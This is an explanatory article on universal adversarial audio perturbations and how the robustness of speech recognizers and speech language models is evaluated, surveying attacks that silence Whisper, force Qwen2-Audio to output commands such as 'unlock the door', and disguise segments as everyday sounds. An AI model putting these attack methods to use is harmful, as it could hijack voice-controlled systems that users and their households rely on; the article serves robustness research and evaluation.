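# Universal adversarial audio and how the robustness of speech systems is evaluated

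## Speech systems and three kinds of robustness claim

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation programs, car controls and captioning services depend on it, and nearly all of it now consists of neural networks. Someone who knows how a network computes its answer can design a faint sound that makes the transcript wrong when added to clear speech, a weakness that ordinary testing does not reveal. Such a sound is called an adversarial perturbation, which means a change to the input chosen to make a model fail. Attackers usually compute a perturbation for a single recording, but a universal perturbation is one fixed sound that can spoil the transcripts of most utterances.

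Researchers and vendors often call a recognizer "robust" to this or other kinds of disturbance. The word covers findings of very different strength, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how speech reaches the recognizer and becomes a transcript.

### From pressure wave to transcript

Speech reaches a microphone as rapid changes in air pressure. The microphone turns them into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI released openly in 2022, takes 16,000 of these measurements (samples) per second, so ten seconds of speech enter it as a list of 160,000 numbers, called the waveform. A purely digital attack changes some of those numbers.

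Most recognizers first convert the waveform into something closer to what an ear picks up. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper does this. Whisper cuts the waveform into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and computes each window's energy in 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. Taking logarithms of these energies gives a log-mel spectrogram, in effect a picture of the sound with 80 rows and 100 columns per second. One part of the network, the encoder, condenses this picture. Another, the decoder, produces the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on the audio and the tokens already written.

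Other recognizers label every short slice of audio with a letter or a blank, then merge repeated letters and remove the blanks. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CC-A-TT, with dashes for blanks, which collapses to CAT. In both designs, everything before the final search for the best word sequence is a formula with derivatives, so an attacker's program can compute, for each of the 160,000 samples, whether nudging it up or down makes the correct transcript less likely.

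Speaker recognition shares the early stages but determines who is speaking. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies verification, in which the network reduces a recording to an embedding, a short list of numbers, and the system accepts the speaker if its similarity to an embedding from an earlier recording reaches a threshold. Spoken-dialogue models answer speech with speech. Some chain a recognizer, a language model and a speech synthesizer, while the end-to-end models that *C3* (2025) compares work directly on representations of the sound. Full-duplex models such as Moshi also receive audio while they speak. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) points out that this matters for security because the microphone never closes and there is no transcript of the user's speech to inspect before the model acts on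 it.

### Measuring errors and perturbations

The usual score for a recognizer is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the recognizer substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct text. If somebody says the ten words "please turn off the light in the kitchen before midnight" and the transcript reads "please turn on the light in kitchen before midnight", the recognizer has made one substitution and one deletion, so the WER is 2/10, or 20%. Because insertions count, the WER can exceed 100% when a recognizer produces a long stretch of nonsense.

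WER also doesn't reflect how much an error changes the meaning. In the example, dropping "the" is harmless and turning "off" into "on" reverses the command, but each error adds ten points to WER. Spelling and formatting can distort the score too. When Radford and colleagues standardized the text before scoring, WER fell by up to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the reference transcripts. Such quirks might explain a rise of one or two points under attack, but a rise from 2% to 60% is far too large.

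For the size of a perturbation, a common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Write x for the waveform and δ for the perturbation, so that the recognizer receives x + δ. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, and

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖), in decibels (dB).

If the perturbation has one hundredth of the speech's norm, the ratio is 100, its logarithm is 2, and the SNR is 40 dB. A higher SNR means a smaller perturbation relative to the speech. At 20 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's norm, and at 0 dB the two norms are equal.

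### Attackers: what they want and what they know

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. A targeted attack has to produce one particular output, which is harder. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a recording of the word "lock". An untargeted attack succeeds with any other transcript, while a targeted one may need "open". Similarly, with voices, the attacker may want the system to mistake a speaker for anyone else or for one chosen person.

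Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. With white-box access, they know all of it, including the network's weights, and can compute the derivatives directly. With black-box access, as Abdullah and colleagues define it, they know little more than the task, for example that the system transcribes English. They can then send the system many inputs and use its outputs to work out how to change the audio, or they can build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks computed from derivatives almost never carried over between speech models, even between two copies trained separately with the same settings. More recently, attacks have carried over between versions of Whisper. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted attacks on the small version alone,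 and these raised the large version's WER to about 53%.

The white-box experiments in *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) show the procedure in its simplest form. Starting from a recording and its correct transcript, the program computes the derivative of the model's error with respect to every sample in the recording, then changes the perturbation slightly in the direction that raises the error. It takes 200 such steps, shrinking the perturbation back to the permitted size whenever it exceeds the limit. For a medium-sized Whisper model, this took two minutes per utterance on one graphics processor. A targeted version, which tried to make the model output "OK Google, browse to evil.com", needed up to 2,000 steps and about 25 minutes. It produced that exact sentence in 53% to 100% of attempts, depending on the Whisper model, but was tested on only 17 recordings.

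### Three claims behind one word

Olivier and Raj classify robustness by whether unfamiliar data, random noise, or an adversary disturbs the system. When judging a claim, it is more useful to ask how many disturbances the evidence covers. Quantifiers such as "on average", "for these", and "for every" express this coverage, but the abstracts of speech papers often omit the one their experiments support.

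One kind of robustness claim concerns **average performance over a distribution** of disturbances. The tester draws disturbances at random, applies them to test recordings and reports the mean result. For image classifiers, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines this as the expected probability that the model classifies the corrupted image c(x) correctly, averaged over corruptions c drawn from a distribution C. A typical speech test, in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), uses Gaussian noise at 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB and echoes computed from measurements of real rooms. Such tests are useful for estimating how a recognizer will cope with traffic or a bad microphone, provided that the distribution resembles the conditions of use. They are poorly suited to measuring resistance to attack,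 because an attacker needs only one disastrous disturbance, and one in a million hardly changes the average.

Olivier and Raj measured how much robustness to random noise can differ from robustness to adversarial attack. They tested the same models on clean speech, on speech mixed with white noise of equal strength (0 dB), and under their untargeted white-box attack, for which they used 75 recordings. The SpeechBrain model in the first row is a conventional recognizer trained on far less data.

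| Model | Clean WER | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

For the large Whisper model, a computed perturbation with a hundredth of the speech's norm did slightly more damage than random noise a hundred times larger. The attack uses the network's derivatives to put its energy where the transcript is easiest to change, while random noise spreads its energy without regard to the network. The small Whisper model did far better than SpeechBrain in white noise, but the two performed almost equally under attack, so the noise test would have misled a buyer worried about attackers.

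**For the attacks tried.** The tester runs a list of attacks and reports how often each reached its goal. The claim covers only those attacks, with the settings the tester chose. Liao and colleagues show how much such a test can miss. Muting Whisper, an earlier attack that places a short sound before the speech to silence the recognizer, raised the WER of an undefended Whisper model to 99.5%. After adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked recordings with the right transcripts, the WER under the same attack was 6.1%, compared with 5.7% on clean speech. But a new attack by Liao and colleagues raised the trained model's WER to 71.3%.

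This reversal disproves a broad claim of robustness but not a narrower one about small added sounds. The defence had prepared the model for small sounds added to the original audio, whereas the new attack alters an internal description of the speech and then synthesizes the whole waveform from it. The narrower claim was already weak, because Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended model. Even the 6.1% comes from an attack that took no account of the defence. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, might have done much better.

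The third kind of claim is a theorem that, for a given recording x and radius R, the system gives the same answer on x + δ as on x for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R. A proof of this is called a certificate. No attack within the radius can change the answer, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The usual method for speech is randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. A certified answer can still be wrong, so researchers also count how many certified answers are correct.

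But the set of perturbations that a certificate covers tends to be small. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified a system that recognizes single spoken keywords. With the strongest smoothing they tried, the median certified radius was roughly one two-thousandth of the recording's norm, which corresponds to an SNR of about 66 dB. The attacks in the table above are 20 to 35 times larger relative to the speech. A certificate of this size also doesn't replace a noise test, because white noise at 0 dB lies far outside the radius, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

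For a fixed system and a fixed set of perturbations, the last two kinds of evidence both bound the system's worst-case performance. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, while a certificate shows that it is no worse than a certain level. Published results often leave a wide gap between the two bounds, and sometimes the figures describe different systems. Shamsaie and Modarressi are careful to make this distinction. Their defence cut the success rate of attacks that force a chosen reply from 91.7% to 8.3% of trials, and they certified 47.0% of decisions at one stated radius. The 8.3% is for the model as deployed, whereas the certificates apply to a slower variant that votes over 1,000 noisy runs. The certified radius measures changes to the model's internal representation of the sound.

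### What a room does to the evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the perturbation reaches the system exactly as the attacker computed it. In a room, a loudspeaker plays x + δ, and a microphone records it along with its echoes and any other sounds. Wang and colleagues represent this process as a function o, so the system receives o(x + δ). Loudspeakers and microphones strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, distance lowers the level, and echoes smear each moment of sound into the next. Speech usually survives these changes, but a perturbation with a hundredth of the speech's norm, tuned sample by sample, is much more fragile. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* that adversarial perturbations often fail when played through a loudspeaker. Shamsaie and Modarressi found that attack success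 against their undefended model fell from 91.7% to 46.3% over the air.

Averages become harder to establish because the tester now needs a distribution of rooms, devices, distances and background noises, and nobody knows which distribution is right. Physical tests sample very few combinations. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) ran its playback experiments on a busy Hollywood street and in a parked car with the engine off. It used one model of desktop loudspeaker, with the microphone 18 inches in front of it and the recording device's own audio processing disabled. These choices are sensible, but changing any of them could change the result.

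A failed attack is also harder to interpret when the audio is played through a loudspeaker. The recognizer may have resisted the perturbation, or the loudspeaker may not have reproduced it, and the transcript looks the same in both cases. Attackers can also account for playback when they compute the attack. When Wang and colleagues trained a network to simulate playback and used it to compute their attacks, success against speaker verification rose by an average of 17.8 percentage points. A low success rate from attacks computed without this step would have reflected the weakness of the attacks as much as the robustness of the system.

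Certificates have a different problem because the set they cover is centred on one particular list of samples. A delay of a few milliseconds, which no listener would notice, can change that list by as much as the norm of the speech itself, thousands of times more than the median radius that Park and colleagues certified. Echoes have the same effect. The defender can instead certify the recording the microphone made, but then the limit R applies to the perturbation as it reaches the microphone, and the attacker can make it louder there by turning up the volume or moving closer.

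## Universal perturbations: one sound for many utterances

Computing a perturbation for a single recording can take minutes, and by then the speaker has finished the sentence. An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech therefore needs a universal perturbation, computed in advance, that works on thousands of sentences not used to compute it.

### A definition with four settings

Let f be the recognizer and D a distribution of utterances, such as sentences from English audiobooks. Let B be the perturbation budget, meaning the limit on a perturbation's size together with the measure of size. Finally, let d measure the difference between two transcripts, and let t be the difference beyond which a transcript counts as spoiled. A perturbation δ within B is universal at share p if

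P[ d(f(x), f(x + δ)) > t ] ≥ p, for x drawn at random from D.

For a targeted attack, the condition in the brackets becomes f(x + δ) = y*, where y* is the transcript the attacker wants.

Whether a sound counts as universal depends on D, B, t and p. A "90% success" rate may count transcripts with a fifth of the words wrong, or only those with half the letters changed. The definition doesn't restrict how the attacker makes δ, so even a sound computed from one recording is universal if it spoils the transcripts of most others. Optimizing a sound on thousands of recordings doesn't make it universal if it fails on new ones, so testers have to measure success on held-out speech, which the attacker didn't use.

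A per-recording attack has an easier task because it can use a different δ within B for each utterance. An attacker who has the recording could also use the universal sound, so the best per-recording attack is never worse than the best universal one at the same budget. Universal perturbations lie within B, so a certificate that covers every perturbation in B covers them too.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, distinguish attackers by how much of the utterance they know. A universal attacker knows none of it, a per-recording attacker knows all of it, and an attacker listening to live speech knows only the part already spoken. Their own attack, which is of the last kind, listens for a few seconds, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates a perturbation for the three seconds that follow. At an SNR of 20 dB, it raised the WER of Wav2Vec 2.0, a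 widely used open recognizer, from 2% to 35.6%. Whenever the perturbation followed without delay, the attack beat a standard one that had the whole utterance. The better-informed attacker could have chosen the same sound, so the standard attack must have missed stronger perturbations available to it. Universal attacks depend on the same kind of imperfect search, so their success rates are also lower bounds on what is possible.

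A sound is universal if it works across many utterances on a fixed recognizer f, and it transfers between models if it also works on recognizers other than f. It can have either property without the other.

Jamming also uses one sound for every utterance, but it masks the speech for people as well as machines. It falls outside the definition of a universal perturbation only because the definition limits the perturbation's size.

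### The 2019 attack on DeepSpeech

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, adapted other researchers' algorithm for attacking image classifiers. They had white-box access to their target, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which labels short slices of audio with letters. For d they used the character error rate (CER) between the transcripts of the clean and perturbed recordings. CER is the WER computed on characters instead of words. They set t at 0.5 so that a misspelling such as "sentense" wouldn't count as a success.

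The algorithm starts from silence, v = 0, and goes through the training recordings one at a time. If v already spoils a recording, the program moves on. If not, it looks for a small addition r that would spoil it, by minimizing

c‖r‖² − loss(x + v + r, original transcript).

The first term keeps r small. The second favors changes that disrupt transcription, because the loss is large when the model gives the original transcript a low probability. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The program adds r to v and clips any sample that exceeds the permitted peak ε. It makes repeated passes through the recordings until v disrupts transcription for the desired share of a validation set. The procedure doesn't guarantee that an addition made for one recording preserves the disruption of earlier ones, but experiments show that it works.

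Neekhara and colleagues trained the perturbation on 5,000 recordings from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers reading English sentences. The perturbation lasted about nine seconds, and they cut it or padded it with zeros to fit each recording. When its peak was about one fortieth of the speech's peak, it succeeded on 89.1% of unseen recordings, compared with 89.5% of the training recordings. The mean CER was 1.11, so the average transcript needed more character edits than it had characters. At a third of that peak, the success rate fell to 56.1%. These levels compare the loudest samples of the two sounds, not their norms, so they aren't SNRs.

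The same sounds worked less well on a second recognizer, built on the WaveNet architecture. The perturbation that succeeded on 89.1% of recordings with DeepSpeech succeeded on 42.1% with WaveNet. A slightly louder one succeeded on 63.3% with WaveNet but did no better than the first on DeepSpeech. Some of WaveNet's errors may therefore have come from ordinary sensitivity to noise, but the experiment doesn't separate that from the adversarial effect.

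The attack also needed the perturbation and the recording to start at the same time. An attacker in the same room as a speaker can't arrange that, so a sound meant for live speech has to work across different starting times as well as different sentences. Optimizing it also requires averaging over room effects.

### Silencing Whisper

Placing the sound before the speech removes most of the timing problem. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, did this with a segment of 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples. Whisper finishes every transcript by producing an end marker, a special token that corresponds to no spoken sound. They looked for a segment a that makes Whisper produce the marker first, so that the transcript is empty. Writing a ⊕ x for the segment followed by utterance x, they maximized the product of

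P(first token is the end marker | a ⊕ x)

over the training utterances, while keeping every sample of a within ±0.02 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. This still fits the definition if one pictures each recording as beginning with 0.64 seconds of silence, to which the attacker adds δ.

They trained a separate segment for each of eight Whisper versions, from tiny to medium, on 2,864 audiobook recordings. The segments silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of 2,939 unseen recordings from the same source, and at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, British television and volunteers. The failures were mostly on long utterances. For the medium version, the utterances that the segment failed to silence averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for those it silenced.

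These results did not carry over to other models. Raina and colleagues tested segments made for the tiny and medium versions on the other sizes, and the segments silenced 0% of recordings in all six pairings. A single segment trained on four English-only versions at once silenced two and left the other two unaffected. The segments were also sometimes less effective when the task changed. When the medium version translated foreign speech into English instead of transcribing English, its segment silenced only 10.5% of French recordings and 50.7% of German ones. A claim of universality for such a model therefore needs to specify both the task and the speech it covers.

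In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) extended the method to speech language models. These models feed the output of a speech encoder into a large language model, which follows written instructions about the audio. On Qwen2-Audio, a 0.64-second segment silenced none of the test recordings, but a 3.2-second segment silenced 99.9% with no limit on its amplitude and 98.3% with the ±0.02 limit. The segment with no amplitude limit was trained on English but also silenced 98.4% of Chinese recordings and 74.0% of German ones.

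On a second model, Granite-Speech, the result depended on the decoding method, a setting unrelated to security. The 3.2-second segment silenced 98.5% of recordings when the model chose the most likely token at each step, but only 46.0% with beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts as it decodes. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to a default that favours longer outputs. A universal attack's success rate therefore depends on the model's configuration, so a report that names only the model is incomplete.

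Some segments were selective. One, meant to silence only women, silenced 92.2% of recordings by women and 14.7% of those by men. Here the attacker wants the system to fail often on one distribution of recordings and rarely on another. This selectivity needed more amplitude. A segment meant to silence English but not Chinese worked on 85.4% of English recordings when its amplitude was unlimited and 18.1% when it was limited.

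### Encoders, speaker checks and noise bursts

Vendors often combine a freely available speech encoder with a language model that they keep secret. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) asked whether access to the encoder is enough to attack such a system. They synthesized a voice giving a command, such as "unlock the door", and recorded the sequence of vectors that the encoder produced for it. They then adjusted a perturbation, without using the language model, so that adding it to any utterance made each of the encoder's output vectors point in the same direction as the corresponding vector for the command.

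On Qwen2-Audio, the perturbation for "unlock the door" made the model output exactly that phrase for 92.6% of utterances, averaged over three unfamiliar speech datasets. The wake phrase "Hey Qwen" was the hardest of the three targets, at 72.8%, even though common misspellings counted as successes. Ziv and colleagues tested only one product, so it remains open whether one sound would work on several products that share an encoder.

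Some voice-controlled systems also check who is speaking. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) optimized one perturbation to both garble the transcript and make the speaker pass for a chosen person. They computed it on Whisper small and three speaker-recognition models, then tested it on other systems. It garbled 84.0% of utterances on Tencent's commercial transcription service, 84.2% on Alibaba's and 60.0% on iFlytek's. The test used 150 utterances, so the first two figures have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The speaker-recognition models, including three not used to compute the perturbation, identified the speaker as the chosen person, out of 81 people, at least 99.9% of the time.

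Sun and colleagues explain this by the near-zero cosine similarity between the gradients of the two tasks, which they take to mean that the tasks don't conflict. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the similarity would be near zero for any two unrelated tasks. The success of the joint attack is better evidence that the tasks don't conflict.

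Attackers can also create universal perturbations without derivatives. *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Reif, Bonasera and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm that needs only the recognizer's transcripts. It starts with 100 random four-second patterns of short noise bursts, each repeated to cover the recording. In every generation, it keeps the patterns that cause the most character errors, combines and mutates them, and penalizes any whose average energy exceeds a set fraction of the speech's. With ten training clips and 30 generations, this takes about 30,000 transcriptions.

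Against Wav2Vec 2.0, with the fraction set at one half, the bursts raised the average WER from 7.1% to 50.5%. The published success rates look higher, but they come from the best run and count a transcript as spoiled if more than 20% of its words were wrong, so one wrong word in a four-word sentence was enough. The finding that a single training clip suffices rests partly on a best run in which 92.7% of transcripts were spoiled. The average WER with one clip was 39.5%, still far above the clean figure. Whisper was less affected, and bursts evolved against Wav2Vec did more damage to it on average than bursts evolved against Whisper itself. Reif and colleagues suggest that Whisper's transcripts changed too little, and too erratically, to guide the search.

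All of these attacks fed the perturbed audio to the recognizer as a file. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) went beyond file input in *GhostPrefix*, the most recent universal attack. They trained segments of about one second, shaped to resemble everyday sounds such as car horns or ventilation, and included room effects in the training. They attacked 13 open recognizers from four families. The segments could garble the transcript, add words of the attacker's choice to the start of an otherwise normal transcript, or replace it entirely.

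| Attack | System | Goal | Budget | Success on held-out speech | Played aloud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | DeepSpeech | More than half the characters changed | Peak about 1/40 of the speech's | 89.1% | No |
| Raina and colleagues | Eight Whisper versions | Empty transcript | 0.64 s before speech, peak 0.02 | 97.8–99.7% | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Empty output | 3.2 s before speech, peak 0.02 | 98.3% | No |
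| Ziv and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Exact command | Added to speech, peak 0.02 | 72.8–92.6% | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Five recognizers, six speaker models | At least half the characters changed; chosen speaker | Measured SNR −7 dB | 60–100%; 99.9–100% | No |
| Reif and colleagues | Wav2Vec 2.0 | More than 20% of words wrong | Penalty above half the speech's energy | 86.0% (best run, ten training clips) | No |
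| Liu and colleagues | 13 recognizers | Chosen opening words; chosen transcript | About 1 s before speech | 97.6%; 93.4% | Yes: 91.5%; 89.5% |

The success column can't be used to rank the attacks because the goals and budgets differ in every row. Even the shared peak limit of 0.02 constrains a short segment before the speech differently from a sound that runs underneath all of it.

### Does loud white noise count?

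Suppose somebody plays the same recording of white noise over every utterance, as loud as the speech itself. If the budget allows an SNR of 0 dB, the recording is a universal perturbation as long as it spoils enough transcripts. In Olivier and Raj's tests, noise at that level ruined most of the SpeechBrain recognizer's output, so a fixed recording of it would almost certainly be a universal perturbation for that model. The large Whisper model was far more robust to the noise, so whether the recording would qualify for that model depends on t.

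So white noise does count whenever the budget is loose enough, and universality alone doesn't show that an attacker has found a weakness peculiar to the network. To show that, the tester needs a control. They add random noise with the same norm and duration to the same utterances, at the same place in the recording, and count the failures again. The difference

P[δ spoils x] − P[random noise of equal norm spoils x]

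is the part of the success that comes from the shape of the perturbation and not from its energy. If the difference is near zero, the attack is jamming, whatever its designers call it. Xie and colleagues built this comparison into their experiment. They matched white noise to their perturbations in duration and SNR, and optimized a universal perturbation against the same recognizer under the same 20 dB limit.

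Neekhara and colleagues compared their perturbation with uniformly distributed random noise of equal peak, and the noise disrupted transcription much less. But sounds with equal peaks can differ in energy. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a norm of about ε√N/√3 over N samples, whereas an optimized perturbation that keeps hitting the limit can approach ε√N. The perturbation could therefore have had up to 4.8 dB more energy than the noise. That difference is probably too small to explain the result, since both sounds were some 30 to 40 dB below the speech's peak and faint random noise seldom causes recognition errors.

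Ziv and colleagues also matched the peak of their random noise to that of the attack, and the noise scored 0% in five separate draws. That result was almost certain for an exact command, because random noise would hardly ever be transcribed as "unlock the door" at any volume. Their control rules out luck, but a more demanding one would be an ordinary recording of someone saying "unlock the door", turned down to the same peak. If the model recognized that too, the attack's success would depend less on adversarial optimization than on the model's sensitivity to quiet speech.

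Reif and colleagues took their random noise from the genetic algorithm's starting patterns, and it barely affected the transcripts. The optimized bursts were allowed to be louder than this noise. As the limit on their energy rose from a fifth of the speech's energy to the same level as the speech, the average WER rose from 11.6% to 66.7%. The study didn't test random bursts of equal energy, so it is unclear how much of this rise came from the optimization. In a listening test, 19 people transcribed the attacked recordings far more accurately than Wav2Vec did, so the bursts didn't drown out the speech for human listeners. However, people might cope equally well with random bursts.

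The perturbation of Sun and colleagues is the most doubtful case. They describe it as imperceptible, but at −7 dB its norm is 2.2 times that of the speech. White noise of that strength might garble many of the same transcripts, and they didn't test any. Their comparison with earlier attacks partly makes up for this. AdvDDoS, a universal attack from 2023, was even louder, at −10 dB, but garbled only 18.0% of utterances on Tencent's service, compared with 84.0% for the new perturbation, so energy can't be the whole explanation. The speaker results are harder to dismiss as jamming, because noise might confuse a speaker model, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model pick the person the attacker chose.

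White noise of equal energy isn't a perfect control either, because it spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, including many where speech has little. A perturbation concentrated in the range of the voice could mask more speech with the same energy, and would do so for any recognizer. A stricter control would copy the perturbation's spectrum and changes in loudness and randomize everything else. If the perturbation did more damage than this control, that would point to something specific to the network.

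### Why one sound can work on so many inputs

Researchers still don't know why universal perturbations exist. The oldest explanation, which comes from work on images, is geometric. A recognizer divides the space of possible recordings into regions with different transcripts, and a perturbation succeeds by pushing a recording across a boundary. If the boundaries near different recordings face similar directions, the same perturbation can push many recordings across them. Neekhara and colleagues regard their random-noise control as support for this idea. The control shows that some directions of perturbation are much more damaging than others for many recordings at once, but it doesn't show that the boundaries are the reason.

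A rival explanation is that the perturbation acts as a signal in its own right and drowns out the speech inside the network, though not in the air. Raina and colleagues measured how sensitive Whisper's first output token was to each part of the input. When their segment silenced the medium version, the token was about 24 times as sensitive to the segment as to the speech. When the segment failed, the token was more sensitive to the speech. This result fits the explanation, as does the encoder attack, which is designed to replace the representation of the speech with that of a command. But sensitivity measures the effect of a small change to the input, not how much each part contributed to the output, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

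If the segment is an artificial "pronunciation" of the end marker, that could also explain why it doesn't transfer between Whisper versions. Raina and colleagues compared the marker's internal representation with those of ordinary word tokens. Words such as "boy" have similar neighbours in every version, but the marker's neighbours differ, presumably because it doesn't correspond to any real sound in training. Each version would therefore need its own pronunciation of the marker.

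Reif and colleagues suggest a phonetic explanation for the noise bursts. Recognizers have trouble with short, sharp consonants such as p, t and k, and the bursts resemble them. This remains a guess, because they didn't compare the bursts with equally strong sounds of another shape. They also found that the attack worked better on synthetic maritime radio messages than on audiobooks. The radio messages share a fixed vocabulary and sentence structure, so a single sound has to work on less varied speech. Speech in narrow domains, such as radio procedure or spoken commands, may therefore be easier to attack universally than open conversation.

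Tests on held-out recordings show that the perturbation also works on new speech similar to the speech in those tests. Raina and colleagues argue that their segment can't overfit because it has only 10,240 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a neural network. But that is still more than the 2,864 recordings they trained on, so the count alone doesn't rule out overfitting.

Playing the recognizer the perturbation without any speech could distinguish the geometric explanation from the dominant-signal one. The attacker's chosen output should still appear if the perturbation acts as a signal of its own, but there is no reason to expect it if the perturbation works by pushing recordings across nearby decision boundaries.

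## How large and how audible a perturbation is

The measure of size in a perturbation budget can decide which of two sounds counts as the smaller. Attacks on speech systems mostly use four measures. Two of them are the norm ‖δ‖, also called the Euclidean norm, and the SNR computed from it. The maximum-sample norm, max|δᵢ|, is the magnitude of the perturbation's largest sample, and the peak-level difference compares that sample with the largest one in the speech:

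peak-level difference = 20 log₁₀(max|δᵢ| / max|xᵢ|), in decibels.

The two decibel scales run in opposite directions. A smaller perturbation has a higher SNR but a more negative peak-level difference.

### A recording of four samples

Suppose a recording has only four samples, x = (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0), where the first two are speech and the last two are silence. Its Euclidean norm is 1 and its peak is 0.8. An attacker could add a click to the silence or a steady hiss to the whole recording.

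| | Click | Hiss |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 0, 0, 0.08, 0 | 0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05 |
| Maximum-sample norm | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| SNR | 21.9 dB | 20.0 dB |
| Peak-level difference | −20.0 dB | −24.1 dB |

The click has the higher peak and the hiss has the larger Euclidean norm, so which one is bigger depends on the measure. The gap between the two measures grows with the length of the audio. Over one second (16,000 samples), a hiss that stays at its peak has 126 times the Euclidean norm of a one-sample click with the same peak. Their SNRs differ by 42 dB even though their peak-level differences are equal.

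All four measures ignore timing. If the attacker moved the click from the silence to the loudest moment of the speech, every number in its column would stay the same, even though listeners might no longer hear it over the speech. The measures also ignore pitch, and people hear some frequencies much better than others. Xie and colleagues warn that norms correlate poorly with what people hear.

A limit on the perturbation alone also doesn't control how loud it is relative to the speech. Several of the attacks on Whisper and Qwen2-Audio kept every sample of the perturbation within ±0.02. A perturbation that reaches this limit has a peak level 32 dB below that of speech peaking at 0.8, but only 14 dB below that of quiet speech peaking at 0.1.

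### Hiding a sound under speech

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency, which is called auditory masking. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used this effect to hide targeted attacks in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They cut the speech into short overlapping windows and computed the power at each frequency. In each window they looked for maskers, which are spectral peaks that are audible in silence and stronger than any others at nearby frequencies. They used a standard formula to estimate how much each masker hides at the frequencies around it, then combined these estimates with the faintest level audible in silence to get the masking threshold, θ, for every time and frequency.

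The threshold can then serve as a budget. In the version that Shamsaie and Modarressi use, D(f, k) is the perturbation's amplitude in window f at frequency k, and the attacker must satisfy

|D(f, k)|² ≤ η² θ(f, k) for every f and k.

They express the budget in decibels as 20 log₁₀ η. At 0 dB, η is 1 and the perturbation can reach the threshold but not exceed it. At −12 dB, its amplitude can be at most about a quarter of the threshold. Their 91.7% success rate against the undefended dialogue model was at 0 dB.

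A masked perturbation can be large by the other measures because loud speech can hide a lot of added sound. Qin and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation's peak in the final stage of their optimization.

The threshold also depends on playback volume, which an audio file doesn't specify. Qin and colleagues follow a convention that sets the loudest component to 96 dB. Someone who turns the volume up may notice sounds that the formula treats as too faint to hear.

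Universal perturbations face a more basic difficulty, because the masking threshold θ depends on the speech, and the attacker has to choose δ before knowing what speech it will be added to. To stay hidden under every utterance, δ must stay below the lowest of their thresholds at each time and frequency. If one speaker pauses where another shouts, δ must be quiet enough there to stay hidden during the pause.

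Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, tested masked universal perturbations on networks that remove background noise from speech. They made the attack easier by giving all the utterances the same background noise and room echoes, so the shared noise could mask the perturbation. Even so, the universal perturbations did only minor damage, whereas masked perturbations computed for single recordings reduced the output to gibberish. Denoisers differ from recognizers, and a better search might find stronger universal perturbations. But the lowest-threshold constraint applies to recognizers too, and it probably explains why most universal attacks on them use a simple limit on peak or energy.

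An adversarial segment played before the speech has almost no other sound to mask it. Liu and colleagues therefore disguised theirs as a phone notification or a car horn, which people can hear but have no reason to question.

### What listeners heard

In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) tested whether people notice universal perturbations that pass the usual size limits. They targeted a small network that recognizes spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop" in one-second clips. The perturbations were universal only in a limited sense, because each had to work only on recordings of one command. On new recordings, they changed the network's answer 41% to 81% of the time on average, depending on the command. Earlier work had treated a peak-level difference below −32 dB as acceptable, and the perturbations met that standard on at least 89% of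 the recordings of each command.

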